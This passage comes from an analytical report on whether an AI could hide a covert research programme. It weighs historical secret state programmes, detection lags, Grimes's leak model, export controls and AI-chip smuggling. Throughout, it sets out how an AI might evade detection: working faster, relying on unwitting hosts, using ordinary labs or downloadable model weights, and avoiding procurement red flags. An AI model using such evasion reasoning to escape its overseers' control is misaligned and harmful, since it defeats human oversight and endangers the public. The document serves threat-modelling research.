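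But an AI can be easier to investigate than a person if someone obtains a copy of it. Researchers could replay Claude Mythos 5's attack under altered conditions, which is impossible with a human suspect. Copies of the same model are also likely to reason in similar ways, whereas human conspirators have different motives and may know different things. One captured copy could therefore help investigators predict what the others would do.

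If the AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can read its records and shut it down without the host's consent. A copy held by the host can be stopped only by the host or a raid, and other copies may survive elsewhere. A hidden programme would therefore be harder to shut down if it used a stolen or freely downloadable model than if it used one available only through a company's website. However, the best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the host would have to provide the computers.

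If an AI were switched off, the human staff might carry on with a project they believed in, or another AI might take it over from the notes. But an institution that loses the only system able to direct its research may be left with equipment that nobody there knows how to use. Argentina avoided that outcome after Huemul, when Balseiro proposed a physics institute that would use the laboratory's abandoned equipment. The institute opened near the lake in 1955.

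## How long have secret state programmes stayed hidden?

Juan Perón revealed Argentina's secret fusion project himself, at a press conference. Other governments have hidden reactors, laboratories and whole industries from foreign intelligence services that were looking for them, sometimes for years. These cases are the best available test of the fourth condition, that an AI's programme would stay unrecognised for long enough.

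The detection lag is the time from a programme's start until an outsider confidently identifies it. Measuring it requires care, because a foreign intelligence service may suspect a programme years before it is confident, and the public may learn of it years after that.

### A reactor with a second secret underneath

In 1955 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, asked a defence official, Shimon Peres, to find out how the country could get the means to make nuclear explosives. France agreed in 1957 to help build a reactor, and by 1958 workers were digging near the desert town of Dimona. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) uses declassified files to reconstruct how the Americans found out.

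The first known tip about Israel's secret reactor project came by accident. In late July 1960 an Israeli oil executive mentioned the project to an American businessman, who told the United States embassy that a power reactor was being built. In September the American ambassador flew past the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli official showing him around, improvised and said it was a textile plant. On 8 December American intelligence agencies concluded in a formal estimate that Israel was building a reactor complex and that one of its main purposes was to make plutonium for weapons. The press reported the story before the end of the month.

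US officials therefore began to suspect the project, became confident about it and saw it made public within six months, but about five years after Ben-Gurion's decision. Cohen and Burr call this a major intelligence failure. They argue that the project might not have survived if it had been discovered a year or two earlier, because Washington could have put pressure on France and on Norway, which was selling Israel a material the reactor needed. By December 1960 the Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office. It asked questions and requested visits but avoided a confrontation.

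The Americans had also missed Israel's plan to build a six-storey plant beneath the site to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each of the eight visits American scientists made between 1961 and 1969. Israel finished the underground plant by 1965 and was producing plutonium by 1966. In April 1967 the visiting scientists reported categorically that no such plant existed. About a month later, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

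Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe an American report from December 1960 that stated outright, and correctly, that Dimona would include the plant. Every later American assessment they know of treated the question as open until the late 1960s. The public got its first detailed look at the plant in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, took his photographs to a British newspaper. The assembly of the devices in 1967 remained secret for 50 years.

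Other countries' intelligence services did worse. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that British analysts wrote in 1961 that the Israeli project's purpose was probably partly military, but West German intelligence was still looking for proof of an Israeli bomb in 1985. How long detection takes therefore depends on who is looking and for which secret. Outsiders can know about a laboratory, and even walk through it, and still be wrong about what it is for. An AI with an openly registered laboratory would be relying on outsiders to make that mistake.

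### Seven detection lags

The table gives dates for seven programmes, with the detection lag in brackets, rounded to the nearest year. Several starting dates are approximate, and some governments have never disclosed what they knew or how they learned it.

| Programme | Start | Suspected abroad | Confidently identified | Public learned | First good evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona | 1955 | July 1960 | December 1960 (5 years) | December 1960 | A businessman's tip | One reactor and an underground plant |
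| South Africa: bomb | 1974 | By 1977 | 1977, for a test site (3 years) | 1977 for the site, 1993 for the bombs | Soviet satellite | Six finished bombs |
| Soviet Union: Biopreparat | 1974 | By 1975 | 1989 (15 years) | 1992 | Defector | About 30,000 staff |
| Iraq: uranium enrichment | 1982 | Late 1980s | 1991 (9 years) | 1991 | Defector, then inspectors | Thousands of staff |
| Syria: Al Kibar | 2001 | About 2006 | 2007 (6 years) | 2008 | Photographs from inside the building | One reactor |
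| Iran: Natanz | About 2000 | Not disclosed | By 2002 (2 years) | 2002 | Not disclosed | Space for about 50,000 centrifuges |
| Iran: Fordow | About 2006 | Not disclosed | By 2009 (3 years) | 2009 | Not disclosed | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges |

The average lag is about six years, but it depends heavily on the starting date. The lags for Natanz and Fordow run from the start of construction. Iran had been working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 1985, and counting from then would raise the lag for Natanz from two years to 17. Counting Dimona from the first digging, which is much harder to hide than plans on paper, would cut its lag from five years to about two.

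A building can be visible without its purpose being clear. American analysts noticed a large, isolated structure near the Euphrates in satellite pictures, but Syria had built an ordinary-looking shell around the reactor inside. In 2007, photographs of the interior, which Israel reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, confirmed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed the building that September, and American officials publicly identified it as a reactor in April 2008.

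South Africa's nuclear programme is the hardest to put a date on. According to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and a South African naval officer spying for Moscow confirmed the preparations. The Soviets told the White House, which sent a plane and a satellite to check. The two countries together pressed South Africa into calling off the test, although the CIA had predicted that threats would not work.

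The programme carried on without the test. American agencies kept watching South Africa's research centre, enrichment plant and test site, which the National Security Archive lists among their targets. But declassified files described by the History News Network show that the agencies did not know how far the bomb work had got in the 1980s. A Polish intelligence officer worked for nearly 15 years inside the state arms company that built the bombs, but for the last four the South Africans knew he was a spy and fed him false information. The full story became public only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six bombs and taken them apart.

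### Biopreparat and its civilian institutes

Biopreparat is the closest historical parallel to an AI that hides a research programme inside a biotechnology company. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but its leaders secretly expanded their weapons work soon afterwards. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. It did make both, but it also ran institutes and factories across the country for the military, and officers in civilian clothes held many of the senior posts.

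This arrangement made innocent explanations easy. A vaccine institute needs microbiologists, sealed laboratories and production equipment, so a suspicious site looked much like an ordinary one in satellite pictures. Some staff thought they were doing public health research, others believed they were preparing defences against a foreign attack, and a smaller group knew the real purpose.

American officials were voicing suspicions about a secret Soviet biological weapons programme by 1975. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some respected American scientists found it plausible, and the argument lasted until researchers could visit the city in 1992.

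The evidence that convinced Western governments came from one defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him while they negotiated the end of the Cold War. A joint team visited four sites in January 1991, but its hosts had cleaned them up beforehand and denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

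Tens of thousands of people kept Biopreparat secret for fifteen years, which is the strongest evidence in the table that an AI could hide a programme too. But no company could count on the conditions that helped Biopreparat. Its staff could not travel freely, the secret police watched them, there was no independent press, and they could expect severe punishment if they talked. Many of them also believed that their country needed the work. In Clymer's story about U3, the laboratory workers could resign, hire a lawyer or call a journalist at any time.

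The Biopreparat case is also relevant to the fifth condition, because the Soviet Union ran the largest known programme of its kind for well over a decade without gaining a decisive strategic advantage from it.

### Iraq, in the building next door

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraq responded by starting a secret uranium enrichment programme, and did much of the work at Tuwaitha. International inspectors continued to visit the centre about twice a year. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, in the buildings where Iraq had declared it, and found it all accounted for. Thousands of people were working on the secret programme in nearby buildings that were not on the inspectors' list.

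The inspectors were doing the job that governments had given them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that this older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq also enriched uranium mainly by a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for signs of it.

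Western intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb, and customs officers intercepted suspicious equipment on its way to Iraq. But Western governments badly underestimated the scale of the programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors found more than 20 after the war.

Inspectors found Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme because Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let them in. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the programme that spring. In June, inspectors arrived at a military base, and while guards kept them out, a convoy left through another gate. The inspectors followed it and photographed enrichment equipment on the trucks as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme within weeks.

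It is less clear how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, written to argue for missile defence, puts the bomb "only months away", where American intelligence had expected it to take years. But inspectors later concluded that Iraq's own plants had produced only a few grams of weapons-grade uranium. An estimate of months makes sense only if Iraq had seized the reactor fuel that inspectors were already monitoring, which it started planning to do after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq would then have had to finish the bomb before anyone who noticed the missing fuel could stop it.

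An AI that works in a laboratory its owner audits would be in a position much like Iraq's at Tuwaitha. Auditors who check only the listed experiments and rooms may give it a clean record for years. Governments addressed this weakness after 1991 by giving inspectors more access to places that states had not declared. Baker finds no known major failure by the strengthened system, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Any violation that nobody has discovered would be missing from that record.

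### What intelligence agencies get wrong

Seven famous cases are weak evidence of how well intelligence agencies do in general. Alexander Bollfrass, a scholar of nuclear intelligence, spent several years in government archives collecting what American, British, West German and East German services had written about other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He compared their estimates with what is now known, and summarised the results in 2018 for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

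By Bollfrass's count, British and American estimates of other countries' nuclear progress were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European services were right about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been about ten times as common as overestimates. The false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, the best-known nuclear intelligence failure of recent decades, were a rare case of overestimation.

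A 90% success rate includes many estimates about countries that were doing very little, which are easy to get right. Each year's correct report on such a country counts as a success, while one bad miss can last for years. The rate therefore does not mean that agencies promptly found nine out of ten secret programmes. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025), Riehle warns that every method of grading intelligence, including checking its accuracy, leaves questions open.

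*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) provides a partial check on Bollfrass's figures. It examines close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build the bomb, and finds that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The agencies were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s, when they missed Dimona, but highly accurate by the 1960s. The article attributes this improvement to learning from early failures. If so, the first few programmes directed by an AI might be the easiest to hide, because investigators would not yet have learned from failing to detect such programmes.

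Bollfrass also looked at what made the estimates better or worse. Larger and more complex programmes were harder to assess correctly, even though there was more to see. Assessments were better where international inspections were stricter, perhaps because simply having inspectors in the country makes secret work harder to hide. Programmes that relied heavily on imports were harder to judge, although foreign suppliers would seem to make them easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan when he was starting out as an importer, yet still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Information about his network did later expose Libya's programme.

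The fourth pattern is that analysts learned a lot from the restrictions a country refused to accept, since these hinted at the options it wanted to keep. Bollfrass reaches a similar conclusion in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a journal article on India and Argentina, and adds that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

That last finding would matter a great deal if the host did not know what its AI was doing. Spies try to learn what a government intends by recruiting its officials or listening to their calls. If the officials sincerely believed that their AI was developing medicines, even a perfect recording of their conversations would support the wrong conclusion. A firm also would not have to sign treaties, so analysts would lose the clue that Bollfrass found so useful.

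### Why the public hears later

Governments that have found a secret programme often keep quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal another country's violation but hold back because disclosure could expose their sources. They find that governments shared more intelligence with international nuclear inspectors once the inspectors became better at protecting it. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* cites Pakistan as a case where protecting sources complicated the early public discussion. It adds that officials can ignore or override evidence for other reasons.

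These delays help a hidden programme only if the government that knows about it does nothing. Israel knew what was at Al Kibar for about six months before it bombed the site, and the public had no part in the decision. For the fourth condition, then, confident identification matters more than publicity, but only if whoever identifies the programme is willing and able to act. Of the seven programmes in the table, only Syria's was ended by foreign force soon after its discovery. Iraq's came to light only after the country had lost a war, and Israel and South Africa went on to build the bomb.

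### How much difference do extra years make?

If the chance of detection is the same every year, a programme's chance of staying hidden for *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*)^*t*,

where *h* is the yearly chance of detection. With *h* at 20%, a programme has an 80% chance of surviving its first year, a 51% chance of surviving three years and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

The table gives a rough check on the 20% figure. The seven lags add up to 43 years, which is about one detection for every six years of hiding, or 16% a year. At that rate, 59% of programmes would stay hidden for at least three years and 17% for at least ten. This estimate is very loose because it rests on seven cases with uncertain dates, and Biopreparat alone accounts for more than a third of the 43 years.

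By the same formula, an AI could improve its chance of staying hidden by working faster, even if it were no better at hiding. With a 20% yearly risk of discovery, finishing a ten-year programme in three years would raise that chance (1 − *d* in the earlier inequality) from 11% to 51%.

In practice, a programme's risk of discovery changes over time. Building work and large purchases attract attention, but a finished plant may then run quietly for years. If the programme keeps growing, the risk rises. Investigators also find the badly hidden programmes first, so one that has stayed secret for ten years is probably well hidden and has a better than average chance of staying secret for another year.

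### How often do insiders talk?

Pasechnik and Vanunu both revealed secrets that satellites and inspectors had failed to settle. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how often such leaks should happen. His model, which Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used mainly to argue against conspiracy theories about science, assumes that each person who knows a secret has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

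*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. The model uses this probability as the average number of leaks per year.

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the surveillance programme, he assumed that 30,000 people, the whole staff of the National Security Agency, had kept the secret for six years, which gives a *p* of about four in a million per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a figure 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous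 to the people keeping the secret.

With that value, a group can keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years only if it has no more than about 2,500 members. The limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years and 251 for 50 years.

The model gives an 82% chance that Biopreparat, with 30,000 people, would leak within 15 years. If only a tenth of the staff knew the real purpose, the chance falls to 17%. With those 3,000 people and the higher leak rate from the FBI case, it rises above 99.9%. Pasechnik's defection in the fifteenth year is compatible with all three results, so the model is of very little use here unless someone can establish who knew what and how likely they were to talk.

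The model fits the inner secrets of Dimona somewhat better. Only a small team assembled the first devices in 1967, so the model would predict 50 years of silence. More people worked in the underground plant over the years, and one of them eventually talked.

Grimes soon had to correct the mathematics. The original equation was right only if the number of people stayed the same. When he applied it to a group whose members gradually died, it showed the chance that the secret was already out rising and then falling, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with a version that adds up the risk over time:

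*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*).

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of people who know at time *s*. The results for groups of constant size did not change. For an ageing group hiding a single event, the number of people at which the risk passes 5% within ten years became 1,328. Grimes reused the general formula in 2021, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

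The correction did not address the deeper objections. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the values Grimes put into the model "completely unsupportable", and another pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing risks in 1972. The model also never gives more than a 63% chance of a leak within the first year, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret, because the part of the formula in square brackets can never be greater than 1.

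The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most thorough case against the model in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that all three of Grimes's examples are secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. The examples also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Snowden took enormous personal risks to expose a closely guarded programme. Hagen also objects to counting an institution's entire staff, since most of them may know nothing about the secret. Counting too many people makes each one look more discreet, which lowers the estimate of *p*, while leaving out the secrets that stayed hidden raises it.

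Hagen's last two points are the most relevant to a hidden AI programme. A programme can stay secret after a leak if nobody believes the leak, just as the officials in Clymer's story disbelieve the warnings about U3. Temporary secrecy is also often enough, since a programme that needs only five years of secrecy still succeeds if it is exposed in the sixth.

### Missing programmes, unusual traces and state protection

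The worst gap in the historical record is that it leaves out the programmes nobody ever found. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was nearly one of them. If President de Klerk had dismantled the bombs without telling anyone, outsiders might still be arguing about whether they had existed.

A few missing cases would change the estimate considerably. Suppose that, besides the seven programmes in the table, three others each ran for 20 years without being discovered. There would then be seven detections in a combined 103 years of hiding, or about 7% a year instead of 16%, and the chance of staying hidden for ten years would rise from 17% to about 49%. These three programmes are hypothetical, and nobody knows how many are really missing. But undiscovered programmes would lower the detection rate, so the 16% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

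Nuclear programmes are also unusually easy to detect. Baker notes that getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation. Most laboratory research leaves no such trace. Biopreparat, the only non-nuclear programme in the table, had the longest lag by far, although one case is not enough to tell how much of that was due to the lack of radiation and how much to the Soviet police state. An AI that needed large data centres would leave other traces, because chips and electricity are hard to hide in bulk, but one that needed only an ordinary chemistry or biology laboratory would be harder to detect, as Biopreparat was.

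The AI has state protection only if its host is a state. Governments can close roads and airspace, turn inspectors away and imprison people who reveal secrets, as Israel imprisoned Vanunu for 18 years. A private firm has to admit police who have a warrant, and it cannot stop employees from leaving for a competitor and taking what they know with them.

On the other hand, the governments in the table had powerful enemies who expected them to seek weapons and watched them by satellite. No foreign intelligence service watches a typical biotechnology start-up. Aum Shinrikyo had no state backing and left plenty of evidence, yet it ran its laboratories for years because the authorities who could have searched them held back. A firm used by an AI would be much easier to search than Dimona or Tuwaitha, but someone would first need a reason to search it.

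## How well do procurement checks and export controls catch hidden buyers?

An unusual order could give someone a reason to search an ordinary firm. Governments have checked purchases for signs of secret weapons programmes for decades, mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. In the best-known cases, though, a supplier or an intelligence agency became suspicious long before officials stopped a shipment.

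### How a control works

Suppose a British engineering firm receives an order for a precision lathe from a company in Malaysia. The firm first checks whether the lathe is on the government's control list, which covers weapons and dual-use goods (items with both civilian and military uses). Many entries set a technical threshold, so a very accurate lathe may need a licence while a slightly less accurate one does not.

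If the lathe is on the list, the firm applies for a licence and names the end user, the person or organisation that will use the goods. In December 1990 Britain's trade minister, Tim Sainsbury, told Parliament that applicants were asked to state "the precise purpose for which the goods are to be used" (Hansard, 1990). Many governments also want a signed statement from the end user. Licensing officials then decide whether the account is believable, and in sensitive cases they consult the defence and foreign ministries. The officials depend heavily on what the exporter writes, and Sainsbury warned that "If that information is not accurate, wrong decisions can be reached."

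Export licensing officials do not always consult the agencies they should. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the Wisconsin Project's study of American exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, found that the Commerce Department had violated its own procedures by failing to refer nuclear cases to the Energy Department and missile cases to the State Department. During those years, all of Iraq's known nuclear, chemical and missile sites obtained American computers through front companies.

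If the lathe is not on the list, the firm may still need a licence under a catch-all rule. Such a rule applies to any goods if the exporter knows that they will help a weapons programme, or if the government has warned the exporter that they might. In some countries, the exporter's suspicion is enough. A catch-all rule therefore has no effect until somebody becomes suspicious.

Customs officers can hold the lathe at the port if the paperwork looks wrong, but they can open only a small share of shipments. After delivery, officials or the supplier may visit the buyer to see whether the lathe is there and what it is making. Banks and suppliers also run know-your-customer checks, which include comparing the buyer's name with lists of banned companies.

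Three groups of supplier countries write most of the shared export control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for producing them, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use technology. Each group has between 40 and 50 members. They agree on the lists by consensus, but each member passes its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Malaysia belongs to none of them.

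UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups and to control exports of related goods. But each government decides what counts as adequate, and the resolution sets no penalty for doing very little. Malaysia, for example, did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

### Steel tubes for Iraq

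In the late 1980s Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing a gun for Iraq that was far bigger than any in existence. British firms made the enormous steel tubes for his company in Belgium, the Space Research Corporation. The project, which Iraq called Project Babylon, went through nearly every step of the British control system.

The firms themselves asked the government whether they needed export licences. In June 1988 Walter Somers, an engineering company in the English Midlands, asked the Department of Trade and Industry about sending metal tubes to Bull's company. In July Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes for an Iraqi petrochemical plant. The department told both firms that they did not need licences. The trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, admitted this to Parliament in April 1990, according to Hansard.

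Walter Somers had been suspicious, partly because Bull's company would not say who the customer was or what the tubes were for. Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative member of Parliament, passed on the firm's concerns to the trade and defence ministries and, he believed, to a third agency. Miller said he had offered, on the firm's behalf, either to withdraw from the contract or to continue so that the government could trace the goods.

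A security service note from July 1988 records that a Ministry of Defence scientist looked at the specification and named gun barrels, the actual use, as one likely use, along with pressure vessels. The note came to light during an inquiry by a judge, Sir Richard Scott. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) prints extracts from his 1996 report.

Scott found that the trade department had made no written record of what Miller and the firm told it, or of the advice it gave them. Its licensing officials therefore could not see that the orders from Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters were connected. The Ministry of Defence was involved in the Walter Somers case but not the Sheffield Forgemasters one, according to John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990). The orders also carried the number of a real petrochemical project. When Walter Somers reported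 that someone had approached it about aiming equipment, officials replied that they would refuse a licence for it. Hansard shows that they took no further action because they saw no link to any other order.

Britain's intelligence services knew about an Iraqi long-range gun by September 1989. A summary that reached the prime minister that December mentioned the gun but not the British companies. According to Hansard, the government told the House of Lords in 1992 that a clear connection with British firms had emerged only in late March 1990. Scott disagreed in part, finding clear evidence that some officials had information before October 1989 suggesting that Walter Somers's tubes were probably for artillery. For certain periods, some of the officials deciding on licences lacked the security clearance needed to read the intelligence, according to The Independent's *'Muddled' communications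 that left officials in the dark* (1996).

On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport, in north-east England, detained eight tubes. Other parts had been leaving the country since early 1989, the last of them five days earlier. An opposition politician said that 44 pipes had already gone to Iraq, but Ridley did not confirm this. Authorities in Turkey and several European countries then stopped more parts on their way to Iraq. Greece charged a British lorry driver with importing a gun, although the British government did not believe he had knowingly done anything wrong, according to the declassified *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker*. Iraq never finished the full-sized gun.

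It is unclear how much credit customs officers deserve. Ministers praised their vigilance, but one member of Parliament said Israeli intelligence had tipped off the government. Another report in The Independent describes a witness who claimed to have traced the tubes for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, before the seizure.

Still, the first warning came from a supplier, Walter Somers, 22 months before the seizure, because the order did not make sense to people who knew about steel. The government failed to record the warning or connect it with others. Scott called the gun "an almost unbelievable concept", which helps explain why officials who had the clues did not put them together. A report that an AI was secretly directing a company's purchases might meet the same disbelief. But Walter Somers became suspicious because its customer would not explain the order, whereas a firm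 buying suitable equipment for a research project it believed in could explain its order fully.

### The Khan network and the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme for about 25 years and built a network of foreign companies to supply it. He later used the network to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Libya placed the largest order. It wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan's network had to buy or make about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article from the London defence think tank RUSI. Investigators later identified about half a dozen key workshops that made or assembled parts, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The best known was a factory in Malaysia owned by Scomi, which supplied tools to the oil industry. The network had placed a Swiss engineer there to oversee production. Scomi's officials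 said they had not known the parts were for Libya or a nuclear programme.

Western intelligence agencies knew more than the factory's owners claimed to know. British analysts picked up scattered clues about Khan's sales in the 1990s. By early 2000 they could see that he was at the centre of an international network, and by March 2002 they knew about the production in Malaysia. Western agencies also had informants inside the network, but they put off closing it down to find out who else Khan was supplying.

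On 4 October 2003 the German ship BBC China, sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop in the Italian port of Taranto. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They took away five, which held thousands of centrifuge parts. This was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Malaysia's police said they learned of the deal from the CIA and MI6 in November, according to The Washington Times (2004).

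Arms Control Today reported that even this search missed another container of parts on the same ship, according to officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The container reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had given up its programme, and the Libyans reported it themselves. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters this was an example of the "failure of export controls". If officials who knew which ship to stop could miss a container, a customs officer with no tip would have had little chance of finding any of the containers.

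The seizure still badly damaged the network. It led to a raid on another supplier in Johannesburg, where police found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. It also gave American and British negotiators physical proof to show the Libyans without revealing all their sources. Libya publicly renounced its programme that December.

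The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) dates Libya's largely secret nuclear programme back more than 20 years. British analysts became confident only around 2003 that Libya was actively pursuing nuclear weapons. The detection lag was therefore about 20 years, longer than Biopreparat's, but for much of that time Libya made so little progress that there was not much to detect.

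In both the British and the Malaysian case, factories delivered parts without a government stopping them, and intelligence helped bring about the eventual seizure. Agencies also had an obvious reason to watch Khan, who was already famous for his work on Pakistan's bomb, but they would have no such reason to watch an ordinary biotechnology firm.

### Could a determined state do without foreign suppliers?

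The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argued that controls on nuclear technology no longer work against a state willing to build its own. He wrote that nearly every state could now make the basic gas centrifuge, which engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. According to MIT News, he found that existing policies would not have prevented past cases.

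Kemp added that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect. If a government can build centrifuges at home and hide them, controlling technology will not be enough, and other countries have to address its reasons for wanting a bomb. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins welcomed the argument but noted that American experts had disagreed since 1945 about whether to focus on restricting supply or reducing demand.

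Libya is a difficult case for Kemp. It had oil money and two decades to work with, and the IAEA found that nearly all the technology in its programme came from abroad and called the procurement network "of decisive importance". Yet Libya never got a working enrichment plant. RUSI reports that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates, partly because the state lacked the capacity to use it. Some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. The CIA had thought Libya paid $100 million for the goods, but the Libyans said they paid $200 million.

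Libya may have failed, as Kemp could reply, because it tried to buy a sophisticated programme instead of learning to build a simple one. But Iran and North Korea, which did learn to build centrifuges, also relied extensively on illicit purchases abroad. Even a state that could in principle do without imports may find them too useful to give up.

Controls can also help by slowing a programme down, even if customs officers never seize anything. At the example discovery rate used earlier, 20% a year, a programme that takes three years has a 51% chance of staying hidden until it finishes. If export controls stretch it to five years, that chance falls to 33%.

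Delays also give investigators more orders, payments and middlemen to follow. The investigation of Khan's network is good evidence that such trails can be useful, though Bollfrass found that programmes relying heavily on imports were harder to assess. Evidence spread across several countries helps only if someone combines it, and in the British gun case officials failed to do this even within one government.

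Kemp's argument is stronger when the host has good engineers or an AI that can replace them. Libya's main shortage was expertise, which an AI might supply. The argument is much weaker for advanced AI chips. Very few companies can make them, so they are the goods on which supply controls are most likely to work.

### Smuggled AI chips

The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to create a large illegal trade.

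CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS based the estimate on press reports and online listings, and warned that both were patchy.

In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI made a newer estimate of the trade in two ways. It first collected allegations about chips leaving legitimate suppliers and adjusted the total for false claims and unnoticed cases. Separately, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how much each sold. Any smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals ought to be similar. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), and the second gave about 700,000.

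Combining them gives about 660,000 by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI compared this with the CNAS estimate for 2024 and one for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, after converting both to the same unit:

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
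| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

*Smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The totals are medians, so the yearly figures do not add up exactly.*

These estimates are not independent, since the ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The ranges are very wide, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but considered rates from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered.

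Epoch AI also points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they may discover years of earlier deliveries, but those chips are already in use. Late discovery of a hidden AI programme's purchases would matter only if it came before the AI had finished.

Clymer's fictional AI, U3, hides on the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, or about 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. But an AI's host might find the chips harder to get than Chinese buyers do. Those buyers have a large grey market, and selling the restricted chips inside China is not illegal.

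### Prosecutions and the Nvidia hearing

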